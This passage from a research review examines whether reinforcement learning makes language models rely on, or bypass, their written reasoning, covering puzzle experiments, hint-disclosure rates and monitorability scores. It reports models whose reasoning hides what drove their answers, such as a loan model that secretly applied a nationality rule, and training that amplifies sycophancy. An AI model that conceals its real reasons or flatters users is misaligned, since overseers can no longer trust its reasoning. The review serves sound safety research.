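|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28% | 11% | 17 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 86% | 76% | 10 | 52% |
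| Minerva Algebra | 96% | 92% | 4 | 26% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 86% | −2 | 13% |

The evidence comes from one small model and four tests, and the accuracies come from separate models, so the match is only suggestive. The model may also have learned to recognise questions that look hard without tracking the gap.

### The other designs in the same model

The remaining reward designs change the reward each route receives. The table below uses a task that the toy model can already answer directly with 85% accuracy, and the bonus and approval figures are again invented.

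| Reward | Earned by the reasoning route | Earned by the direct route | Pull toward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only grading, including RLVR | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| The same, with a writing cost of 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| The same, with 0.20 for good-looking steps | 1.10 | 1.05 | +0.05 |
| Preference reward from a judge who likes agreement | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Answer-only grading, with 0.20 for relying on the reasoning | 1.10 | 0.85 | +0.25 |

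A length penalty has the effect in the second row only if the model writes less when it answers directly. A model that writes 500 words and then answers from the question alone receives the same penalty as one whose answer depends on all 500. The penalty pushes both models to write less, but it favours neither route until the cuts remove steps that the answer needs.

Process supervision rewards the steps whichever route produces the answer, so in the third row it adds 0.20 to both sides and leaves the pull unchanged. The policy gradient gives the same result, because a score that depends only on the question and the reasoning is constant once the reasoning is written, and its contribution to the answer term averages to zero. The score directly reinforces only the reasoning tokens, though it may also affect the answer through the weights they share. Giving the score only for right answers,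 as *LongTraceRL* does, changes little. The two routes would then receive 1.08 and 1.02, for a pull of 0.06.

Process supervision can still change the pull indirectly by changing how useful the text is. If the model learns to reason better and the reasoning route becomes 95% accurate, the pull doubles to 0.10. If it learns to write steps that score well but lead to the right answer only 80% of the time, the pull falls to −0.05. A penalty for certain remarks works the same way. It makes them rarer but doesn't make the model rely more on the remaining text.

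A preference reward replaces accuracy with approval. If the judge tends to approve of answers that agree with the user, and the user has stated a view in the question, the model can predict much of the approval from the question alone. Careful reasoning may even cost approval by leading to answers the user dislikes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let *A* be the share of responses that agree before training. When training pushes only weakly toward higher reward, the change in that share is approximately:

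β × *A* × (1 − *A*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting the user)

Here β is the strength of the push. Agreement grows if agreeing responses get higher rewards on average, and it grows fastest when the model starts out agreeing half the time, where *A* × (1 − *A*) is 0.25. For a model that agrees 2% of the time, the product is only about 0.02. Under strong training, the averages can be misleading because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest.

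This analysis covers what the model says, not whether it reasons in writing first. A model could agree with the user directly, or it could write an argument for the user's view and follow it. A preference reward therefore has no fixed effect on *L*, and the −0.05 in the table holds only for a judge whose approval is easier to win without reasoning.

Of these designs, only a reward for reliance directly reinforces answering through the written reasoning. Yu and colleagues added their CIR and SR scores to the reward, and both scores rose while accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR. Such a reward is only as good as its measure of reliance, because it reinforces anything that raises the score, even if the model doesn't rely more on its reasoning.

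### Why useless text can survive training

A 2025 essay, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that training often won't remove reasoning that has stopped helping, and compares the leftover text to organs that have outlived their function. Early in training, a model may do better when it writes out its reasoning, so training makes that reasoning more common. Meanwhile, the model gets better at answering directly. Once it can do equally well without the reasoning, the reward no longer favors keeping or dropping it, so the reasoning stays about as common as it was at that point. This fits the policy gradient, in which the push on unused reasoning averages to zero. A length penalty would favor dropping the reasoning.

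Useless text can also spread because it tends to appear alongside something useful. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that anyone can read off the text, the equation is:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance (Cov) is positive when responses with the trait gain probability. For example, suppose 30% of responses include a summary of the question, and an update multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.14 on average and the probability of the others by 0.94. The covariance is 0.30 × 1.14 − 0.30 = 0.042, so the share with a summary rises to 34.2%.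 This can happen even if the summary didn't cause the higher reward. By the same equation, a trait that no response shows can't grow, because its covariance with ω is zero.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a single letter, and each question came with another person's suggestion. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it followed almost none. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes, but it explains changes after they happen and doesn't predict the course of training.

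In the main experiment behind the vestigial argument, Arditi and colleagues (*Do models say what they learn?*, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fictional loan applications and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, with smaller rewards for the layout. After training, its recommendations followed the rule 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually where the model restated the application.

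For the essay, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for an analysis. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept about half to two thirds of its gain over guessing. The essay concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

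That conclusion is too strong, because the model mostly used its reasoning when it had some. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the question and kept the reasoning the same. About 85% of the recommendations didn't change, whereas nearly all of them should have flipped if the model had been ignoring the reasoning. The reasoning omitted nationality but conveyed the decision through its tone, treating the same $1,090 shortfall as minor for a Canadian applicant and as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

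One commenter on the study suggested that the model decides when it reads the nationality, writes reasoning to match, and then reads the decision back from the text. Arditi then let the model add to the old reasoning after the switch. The share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%, and in one case the model added a sentence that reversed its recommendation. The text may therefore have been largely unnecessary even though the answer depended on it. A clearer example of unnecessary text is the placeholder that a Llama model wrote in Yu and colleagues' study, since a reward for right answers creates no pressure to remove it.

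Arditi and colleagues also tried rules based on other attributes, such as income, education or gender. Before training, they measured whether the model was right more often when its reasoning used the attribute. Training tended to make the reasoning use the attribute more if doing so had made the model right more often, and less if it had made the model right less often, even though the rule depended on the attribute. For example, if the rule is to approve only applicants who spend more than they earn, a model that brings up income will at first usually argue for the wrong decision. Reasoning that mentions income then scores worse, so grading only the answer can produce mild concealment even if nobody penalises the reasoning itself. The changes were modest, and they call these results preliminary because it is hard to judge whether reasoning uses an attribute or only mentions it.

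### Where the toy model breaks down

Real networks blend the two routes, but the toy model assigns each answer to only one. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure how sensitive an answer is to small changes in each earlier token, then calculate how much of the total sensitivity comes from the question and how much from the reasoning. Both can contribute to the same answer. In a blended network, *L* is closer to a weight than to a probability, and accuracy need not fall between 0.40 and 0.90. A model that checks its reasoning against a direct guess could be more accurate than either route alone.

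The toy model also leaves out where training starts. If one adjustable number sets *L*, the probability of taking the reasoning route, the policy gradient for that number is *L* × (1 − *L*) × the pull. With a pull of 0.50, the gradient is 0.125 when *L* is 0.50 but only 0.005 when *L* is 0.01. A model that almost never reasons gets few chances to learn that reasoning earns more reward. Tsilivis and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers and showed the working in only 10% of examples. The models never learned to produce the working, so reinforcement learning had none to reinforce.

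*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, shows that a model's starting point can affect which strategy it comes to favour, even between strategies that receive the same reward. If two strategies are rewarded equally and both do better than a third, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead, because training samples it more often and so reinforces it more. With small batches, chance in the first few steps can determine which one becomes dominant. Geodesic presents these toy models as aids to intuition, not as proof about language models. There is some evidence of the same pattern in real training. Across 40 tasks, Yu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between CIR before and after RLVR, and of 0.62 for SR.

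Finally, the same reward can have different effects under different training procedures. Fang and colleagues found that, early in training, the standard method could make their model choose one mode almost every time. That method averages the update over all the tokens in a response, so the token that chose between a long and a short response had little weight, especially in long responses. Jia and colleagues deliberately changed the update. In one version, the model writes and earns rewards as usual, but the update can't directly strengthen the answer's attention to the question. This favours the reasoning route, even though the reward still doesn't depend on which route the model took.

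## Answer-only grading on tasks a model can answer directly

In theory, rewarding right answers makes a model rely on its written reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning makes right answers more likely. In April 2026, Yu and colleagues at Stanford tested this by training small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, once with written reasoning and once without. On many of the puzzles, the reasoning did not improve accuracy.

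### Forty tasks, with and without reasoning

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had not yet been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzle types whose answers a program can check. Yu and colleagues looked for tasks that the model got right some of the time, so that it had successes to learn from and room to improve. The tasks included ciphers, letter counting, number puzzles, geometry and matrix operations. For each task, they trained on 20,000 examples, sampled eight responses per question and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

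CIR measures the reasoning's effect on the answer, and SR measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. Between the start and end of training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

A fall on 19 of 40 tasks is about what one would expect if the training had no consistent effect, so it doesn't show that answer-only grading generally lowers reliance on reasoning. The study claims only that the training does not reliably raise the two scores. The 18 tasks with a CIR near zero are more informative, because on those tasks the trained model's answer barely depended on what it had written.

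A low CIR can be a false alarm, though, if the model finds the answer early and then checks it at length. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a control, which was the study's most useful step. For each task, they trained another copy of the model with the same settings and reward, but told it to give no explanation and opened the answer for it right after the question, so it had no room to reason in writing.

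| Scores of the reasoning model after training | Average accuracy advantage over the direct-answer model |
|---|---|
| CIR and SR both below 0.15 | −5.3 percentage points |
| At least one score higher | about +18 percentage points |

Removing the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, as it should have if the low scores had come from long checks after useful work. This control doesn't establish bypass by itself, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and the reasoning model might have done in writing what the other did internally. CIR addresses this by testing the reasoning model itself. Together, the two results make a good case that on these tasks the model didn't need its written reasoning and made little use of it.

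A control like this works only if the model can't write out its reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models in a "no-think" mode, in which the prompt contains an empty block where the reasoning would go. The models learned to reason in the response instead. For the 8-billion-parameter version, responses to competition maths problems grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Treating that run as direct answering would have credited direct answering with gains that came from written reasoning. The Stanford control is stricter because the model starts inside the answer, which should contain only the solution to be checked.

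### The geometry task and the matrix task

One geometry problem is to find the orthocentre of a triangle from the coordinates of its corners. After training, the 3B model wrote out slopes and line equations, then calculated where the lines cross. Each step used the result of the one before. Both CIR and SR rose.

In the matrix task, the model gets a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as mirroring the grid, removing a column or replacing every 8 with a 6. In its reasoning, the trained model wrote that it would perform the operations in order, listed them and stopped without writing any intermediate grids. Accuracy rose while both scores fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned shortcuts, but they don't identify them.

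After the same training, models still wrote out their working on some other tasks. To solve 91*a* + 101 = 2103, a trained model wrote that it subtracted 101 and divided by 91 to get 22. For a four-by-four sudoku, however, it wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules. DrGRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, produced almost identical texts on the five tasks where it was tested, so this contrast probably doesn't depend on details of the standard algorithm.

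The model had not mastered the matrix and sudoku tasks without writing. Across eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, including these two, accuracy levelled off at around 30%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few hundred worked solutions, accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63% under the same reward. Useful reasoning therefore existed for these tasks, but the model wasn't producing it. Whether a task is "directly answerable" depends on the model. Bypass appears when the steps a model can currently write add nothing to its direct answer, either because the direct answer is already good or because the steps are poor.

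### Whether the bypass was there from the start

The rank correlation of 0.40 between CIR before and after training suggests that part of the bypass existed before training. The eight tasks just described support this. Their average CIR was already only about 0.1 before training and fell to about 0.05, while SR fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. The researchers picked these tasks for their low final scores, so they are not typical. On these tasks, which had the most bypass, training mainly preserved and strengthened a tendency the model already had.

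CIR may overstate that habit, because it can be low when a model is unsure of its answer. If the full reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.10, a tenfold increase, the divergence is only about 0.03 bits. An untrained model that often guesses could therefore depend on its reasoning more than its starting CIR suggests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a conclusion that at first seems to contradict the Stanford results. It proves that answer-only grading makes correct reasoning more common, provided that a right answer is more likely after correct reasoning (probability α) than after incorrect reasoning (probability β). If a share *p* of responses contains correct reasoning, the average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. Responses with correct reasoning beat that average by:

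α − [*p*α + (1 − *p*)β] = (1 − *p*) × (α − β)

With *p* = 0.30, α = 0.90 and β = 0.40, the advantage is 0.35. A model that can often answer directly will also often be right after bad reasoning, which raises β. At β = 0.85, the advantage falls to 0.035. According to the paper, the gap between α and β should widen during training as reasoning improves and lucky answers become rarer. But on a task that the model is learning to answer directly, β rises too, and the gap can close. The theorem and the Stanford results are compatible because they describe tasks with different gaps.

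*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) also emphasizes the central role of the starting model. It treats thoughts as actions that don't directly affect the environment, and predicts that reward will make thinking more common in models that already do better when made to think first.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, the change in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in SR, but only 0.17 with the change in CIR, which is too small to distinguish from chance with this many tasks. A large accuracy gain therefore suggests that the reasoning has become more complete, but it is only weak evidence that the model relies on that reasoning more.

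The 50-point mark is not a sharp boundary either. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, a counterexample within the study to the idea that answer-only grading erodes reasoning.

Higher scores don't mean the reasoning is right, however. In the study's example from MATH, the trained model had to find the area enclosed by *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. An answer checker would give this response full marks. Nobody can tell from the text whether the model reached the number by accident or fitted the triangle to an answer it already favoured.

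### Other model sizes and Llama

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and with Llama-3.2-3B. All three ended with low scores on some tasks. Bypass was most widespread in the 1.5B model, where most tasks finished with low CIR and SR. Even the orthocentre task seems to have collapsed at that size, into the bare instruction to use a formula. (The appendix attributes this example to the 3B model, but the main results show that model improving on the task, so the label is probably a slip.)

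The 7B model wrote clearer and more complete reasoning as training went on, and SR generally rose, yet CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. This could mislead someone checking the model more than a vague plan would, because the reader can at least see that a vague plan leaves out the working. A full solution looks like the source of the answer even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

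These comparisons across model sizes are rough because the researchers chose the tasks to suit the 3B model. A task of medium difficulty for that model may be easy for the 7B model, making direct answering more likely, or too hard for the 1.5B model, leaving it with no useful steps to write.

### Similar results elsewhere

A year earlier, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had seen the same collapse on stories about people's beliefs. In a typical story, several characters move a tangerine between containers, and the model must say where one character thinks another thinks it is. The researchers rewarded Qwen2.5 models for right answers and for the layout of the response. Responses from all models of 3B and below became much shorter. The 1.5B model's shrank by 88.4%, while its accuracy on the Hi-ToM test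 nearly doubled. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or the wording of the instructions. The 7B models kept writing at length.

For comparison, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the correct answers alone, with no reasoning in the training examples:

| Model | Hi-ToM accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning with reasoning | After fine-tuning on bare answers |
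|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| 1.5B | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 3B | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| 7B | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |

This is a looser control than the Stanford one, because fine-tuning shows the model the right answer to every question, while reinforcement learning only scores its attempts. It still shows that models of every size could learn the task without writing out their reasoning. The 7B model kept its reasoning, which fits the theory that rewarding answers does not steadily push a model to drop unnecessary text. The length of the text is therefore a poor guide to whether a model bypasses its reasoning. Reasoning from a 7B variant raised another model's accuracy on the hardest questions from 30.5% to 77.3%, even with the concluding sentence removed, but nobody tested whether the 7B models relied on their own reasoning.

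Several studies of other tasks found that reasoning shrank or could be dropped with little loss in performance. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), models read several candidate solutions to a problem and then gave a final answer. During training, their own reasoning often shrank to a repetition of the format instruction, and a version trained without reasoning was only slightly less accurate. The candidate solutions already contained most of the work, so the models had little left to write. *GenCLS++* (2025) reports that response length in text classification fluctuated and could fall rapidly, which led its developers to train without reasoning. *Think or Not Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without reasoning on image classification. According to *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition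 with Large Multimodal Models* (2026), training without explicit thinking can do better on such tasks, especially for smaller models.

Difficulty matters within a single subject too. For questions about audio recordings, *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that fine-tuning on direct answers did very well on easy questions, while reinforcement learning with reasoning did better on medium and hard ones. Jia and Mu planted errors in models' reasoning, without training the models further, and saw a similar gradient across 29 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of runs on high-school psychology and in 53.7% on global facts. Facts about the world are usually recalled rather than derived, so Gemma probably followed the error more often there because it was uncertain of the answer and easily swayed. A model may therefore follow its written reasoning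 even when the task doesn't need any.

### Objections and counterexamples

Any score based on cutting the reasoning short depends on where the model states its answer. In *CRoS*, a University of North Carolina study, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence that gave away the answer into a model's reasoning and varied only its position. A truncation score closely related to CIR varied from 0.25 to 0.68 with position. If training teaches a model to state its answer earlier, CIR can therefore fall even though the model used its reasoning just as much to find the answer. This objection weakens the count of 19 falling tasks more than it weakens the control, which compares accuracy without cutting the text. However, the control still relies on CIR and SR to group the tasks.

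Chance variation between training runs is another reason not to draw conclusions from changes in individual tasks. Mendi and Bent saw their reliance measure move by up to 18 percentage points when they changed only the random seed. An average over many tasks, like the 18-point advantage for reasoning, is less affected by this variation than the change in CIR score on any single task.

The North Carolina study also provides a counterexample from a different model family. It trained Gemma-3-4B on logic and number-grid puzzles, then tested it on five other kinds of puzzle chosen because reasoning helps with them. With the usual reward for correct answers and a small reward for formatting, average reasoning length rose from 1,331 to 1,890 tokens. One would expect no collapse on tasks where written reasoning helps. Fu and colleagues' causal tests also favour RLVR.

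Although the reasoning got longer, right answers were no more likely to come with correct reasoning. Gemma's accuracy rose from 36.0% before training to 44.2% after, and the share of responses in which a judge model found both the answer and the reasoning correct rose from 15.3% to 18.8%. Correct reasoning became more common, as the theorem predicts, but it accompanied about 43% of right answers both before and after training.

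The same experiment also checked for omission, which few others do. Yu, Chen and colleagues gave the model hints pointing to wrong answers and looked at cases where it switched to those answers. A judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of cases before training and 18.8% after. Under a stricter test, which required the text to name the hint's source or the supplied answer, the rate rose from 12.1% to 13.3%. The direction of the change depends on the criterion, so these results are not evidence that answer-only grading changed how often the model left out the hint.

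The main limitations of the Stanford results are that all the models had at most 7 billion parameters and that many of the puzzles need only a few operations. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain why bypass can't spread to everything. A fixed number of passes through a network can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work, so each task has a maximum accuracy that a model can reach without using the content of its reasoning, however developers train it. In one test, models had to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Small models trained with reasoning solved this task at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the reasoning, even after reinforcement learning.

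Erasing the written reasoning lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on the maths tests MATH-500 and AIME. Models trained with answer-only grading showed the same pattern. Part of the loss may come from the disruption of erasing text rather than from the missing content. Testing a model trained to answer directly on the same problems would show how much of the lost accuracy it could recover without writing.

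## Long training runs with verifiable rewards

The puzzle experiments by Yu and colleagues were short. One pass through 20,000 examples in batches of 128 takes about 156 updates, while the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1 alone took 1,700. Longer runs, mostly on maths and other harder material, often gave more favourable results. In some studies, the answer depended more on the reasoning after training, and in others the reasoning disclosed more of what had influenced the answer, though a few studies found the opposite.

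### The causal structures of released models

In September 2025, Fu and colleagues applied their tests with random reasoning and misleading remarks to ten released models, using six maths and logic benchmarks for each. Their ideal is the causal chain, in which only random reasoning lowers accuracy. DeepSeek had made three of the models by distillation, which uses no reward and trains a smaller model to imitate the responses of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1.

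| Models | Main training | Tests with a causal chain | Tests on which random reasoning lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | Instruction tuning or preference training | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 30 |
| Three distilled models | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 9 of 18 (50%) | 17 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR and other stages | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 |
| QwQ-32B | Almost entirely RLVR | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 |

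The last column supports a narrower conclusion than Fu and colleagues' claim that RLVR improves the causal structure and distillation does not. On eight of the nine tests where a distilled model fell short of a causal chain, its reasoning did affect the answer, but the misleading remark affected it too. The distilled models therefore bypassed their reasoning about as rarely as the two models trained with RLVR, which differed in that the misleading remark rarely swayed them.

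The comparison with chat models is also uneven. All 14 tests on which random reasoning made no significant difference involved ChatGPT, GPT-4 or one of two Llama 2 models, all from 2023 or earlier. The fifth chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, used its reasoning on all six tests and showed a causal chain on three. One of the distilled models and QwQ-32B share its base model, and they showed causal chains on three and five tests respectively. These three models come closest to a fair comparison in the study, but there is only one of each kind.

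The labels also provide little information about DeepSeek-R1's long thinking, because the test keeps the later explanation fixed and so blocks the main path from the thinking to the answer. Randomising the thinking never lowered accuracy by more than 1.9% of the possible fall on any of the six tests. Randomising the explanation lowered it by between 8.3% of the possible fall, on a reading-based logic test, and 72.1%, on addition. But the model could still find its result in the intact thinking, so these figures may also be too low. Measuring the combined effect of the thinking and the explanation would require randomising both at once, but the study changed only one at a time.

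*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares pairs of models from the same company and finds much larger gaps. It scores how necessary the written reasoning was to the answer. On maths, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4% and a 32-billion-parameter R1 scored 91%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini scored 9% and 88%. The paper attributes the gaps to reinforcement learning, but the 32-billion-parameter R1 is presumably a distilled model, since R1 itself is far larger. If so, it learned to depend on its reasoning by imitation, which fits the last column of the table above. The paper also reports that Grok and Gemini models don't follow the pattern. On a sentiment task, Grok-4 scored 7% without its reasoning mode and 1.4% with it.

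### How the structure changed during training

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of RLVR, so Fu and colleagues also ran RLVR themselves. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B for 2,000 steps on maths word problems, using GRPO, the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used for R1. The two were the base version, which had only learned to continue text, and the Instruct version, which had also learned to follow instructions. They tested saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, on MATH-500, addition, multiplication and three logic tests. The table averages the six tests equally and gives each effect as a share of the largest possible fall in accuracy.

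| Starting version | Step | Causal chains, out of 6 | Effect of random reasoning | Effect of misleading remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 41% | 56% |
| Base | 600 | 1 | 68% | 15% |
| Base | 1,000 | 0 | 63% | 11% |
| Base | 2,000 | 2 | 65% | 15% |
| Instruct | 0 | 1 | 61% | 7% |
| Instruct | 200 | 2 | 53% | 8% |
| Instruct | 1,000 | 3 | 63% | 13% |
| Instruct | 2,000 | 4 | 59% | 5% |

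The base version changed most in the first 600 steps. On addition, it at first lost only 5% of its accuracy when given random reasoning, but by step 600 it lost 98%, presumably because it had begun to do the sums in writing. After that, neither average changed much.

The Instruct version already relied on its reasoning, and 2,000 steps of RLVR did not increase that reliance. Its count of causal chains still rose steadily from one to four, because the misleading remark no longer had a significant effect on three tests. On MATH-500, the remark's effect fell from 13% to zero. On LogiQA, the reading-based logic test, it fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, but that was enough to make it non-significant. On addition, it rose from 7% to 20%, after reaching 58% at step 1,000. The remark's effect therefore varied considerably even as the count rose steadily. Most encouragingly, all three logic tests ended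 as causal chains even though the training contained only maths.

Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a decline in spurious features, meaning cues that tend to accompany right answers without determining them. To measure this, they added irrelevant numbers to the MATH-500 problems, such as values for *a* and *b* in a question about a function of *x*. During the Instruct run, the share of accuracy lost to these additions fell from 39% to about 17%. Across both runs, smaller losses went with more causal chains, but the link is suggestive at best (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065). That p-value corresponds to eight checkpoints, so the calculation must include the two starting points, where both changes are zero by definition.

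Fu and colleagues also used the altered problems in a controlled comparison of RLVR and distillation, training the base version on the same dataset with each method. Distillation gave higher accuracy on the original problems, but RLVR gave higher accuracy on those with irrelevant numbers. When RLVR followed distillation in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both scores rose and the gap between them narrowed. This is better evidence about the training methods than the comparison of released models, but it concerns distraction, not whether models use their written reasoning or answer directly. A model could include the irrelevant numbers in its written reasoning and follow that reasoning faithfully to a wrong answer.

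### Anthropic's hint study and its plateau

The early evidence on omission also came from released models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) examined cases where a cue had influenced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

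Later that year, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported lower disclosure rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also tracked disclosure while training a Claude model with rewards for right answers to maths and coding problems, without scoring its reasoning. They gave it hint tests on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Disclosure rose early on, by 63% in relative terms on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at about 28% and 20%. The paper concludes that more training of this kind is not enough for reliable disclosure. Theory also suggests this, because an answer-only reward gives a model no credit for mentioning a hint.

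The trend in disclosure rates is more informative than the rates themselves. *Lie to Me* (2026) reran the hint test on DeepSeek-R1 and found a disclosure rate of 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. It attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge that counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgement. A rate of 28% therefore depends on the hints and judge used. Comparing checkpoints from the same run avoids most of this problem.

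### Early gains across different training data

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined whether the early rise depends on the training data. They started with Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, both of which already wrote long reasoning. They trained each model for 800 steps on maths, code, science, instruction following (where a program checks whether a response obeys stated constraints) or a mixture. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for layout.

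They measured monitorability with g-mean squared, using hints such as a professor's opinion, leaked grading code and an answer from unauthorised access to a system. These are the average gains for the two models on science, code and general questions:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
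| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The way the gains are calculated exaggerates the contrast between the columns. The early gain uses the best score in the first 300 steps, and the late gain starts from that same score. The best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so this method tends to overstate the early gain and understate the late one. The pattern is probably still real, because Anthropic's plateau does not depend on this calculation, and Xiong and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitorability study also found early gains that did not last.

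The choice of training data had a large effect on monitorability. Training on science alone lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability slightly on science questions and substantially on code. Instruction-following data helped even when it came late. Models that trained for 600 steps on the other data and then 600 on instruction following reached peak monitorability of 0.639 (Qwen3-4B) and 0.566 (the distilled model). Without instruction following, the peaks were 0.542 and 0.420. The two-stage models trained for longer, but late gains elsewhere in the study were small, so the extra steps probably don't explain the whole difference.

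Accuracy improved in most runs, but monitorability did not reliably improve with it. The correlation between the two was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others.

### What went with the gains inside the models

Xiong and colleagues found that higher monitorability was accompanied by lower entropy and a shift in attention. Lower entropy means that the model was less uncertain about each next token, and its responses became more uniform. On medical questions, the distilled model's entropy and monitorability correlated at −0.82. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Monitorability rose when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and tended to fall when the answer attended more to the reasoning.

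They conclude that the gains came mainly from narrower outputs and more attention to the prompt, not from stronger reliance on the reasoning. Disclosure can therefore improve without any reduction in bypass. The hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention the hint more often. A monitor will then detect the hint even if it influenced the answer without passing through the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that the score could create a false sense of monitorability for this reason.

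The attention evidence isn't conclusive. Each token's attention weights add up to a fixed total, so more attention to the prompt usually means less to something else, and the weights don't measure causal effects. The researchers got a more favourable result from a more direct test, in which they altered the conclusion at the end of a piece of reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability generally followed the altered reasoning more, while results for the distilled model were mixed. But a model may follow an altered conclusion just by copying the last line, so this test doesn't show that the earlier steps mattered.

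In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for internal changes in OLMo-2-1B at 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600 of an RLVR run. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. A probe applied to the final answer token distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar probes applied to the reasoning steps did little better than chance. Probes that detected planted arithmetic errors were about equally accurate at every checkpoint.

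These results fit the idea that RLVR mostly changes how a model gets from reasoning it could already produce to its final output. But accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the period, so there was little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint is also at step 200, by which point much of an early gain like the one Xiong and colleagues saw could already have happened. A probe can detect information without showing whether the model uses it, so the study does not measure either route.

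### Studies that found a decline

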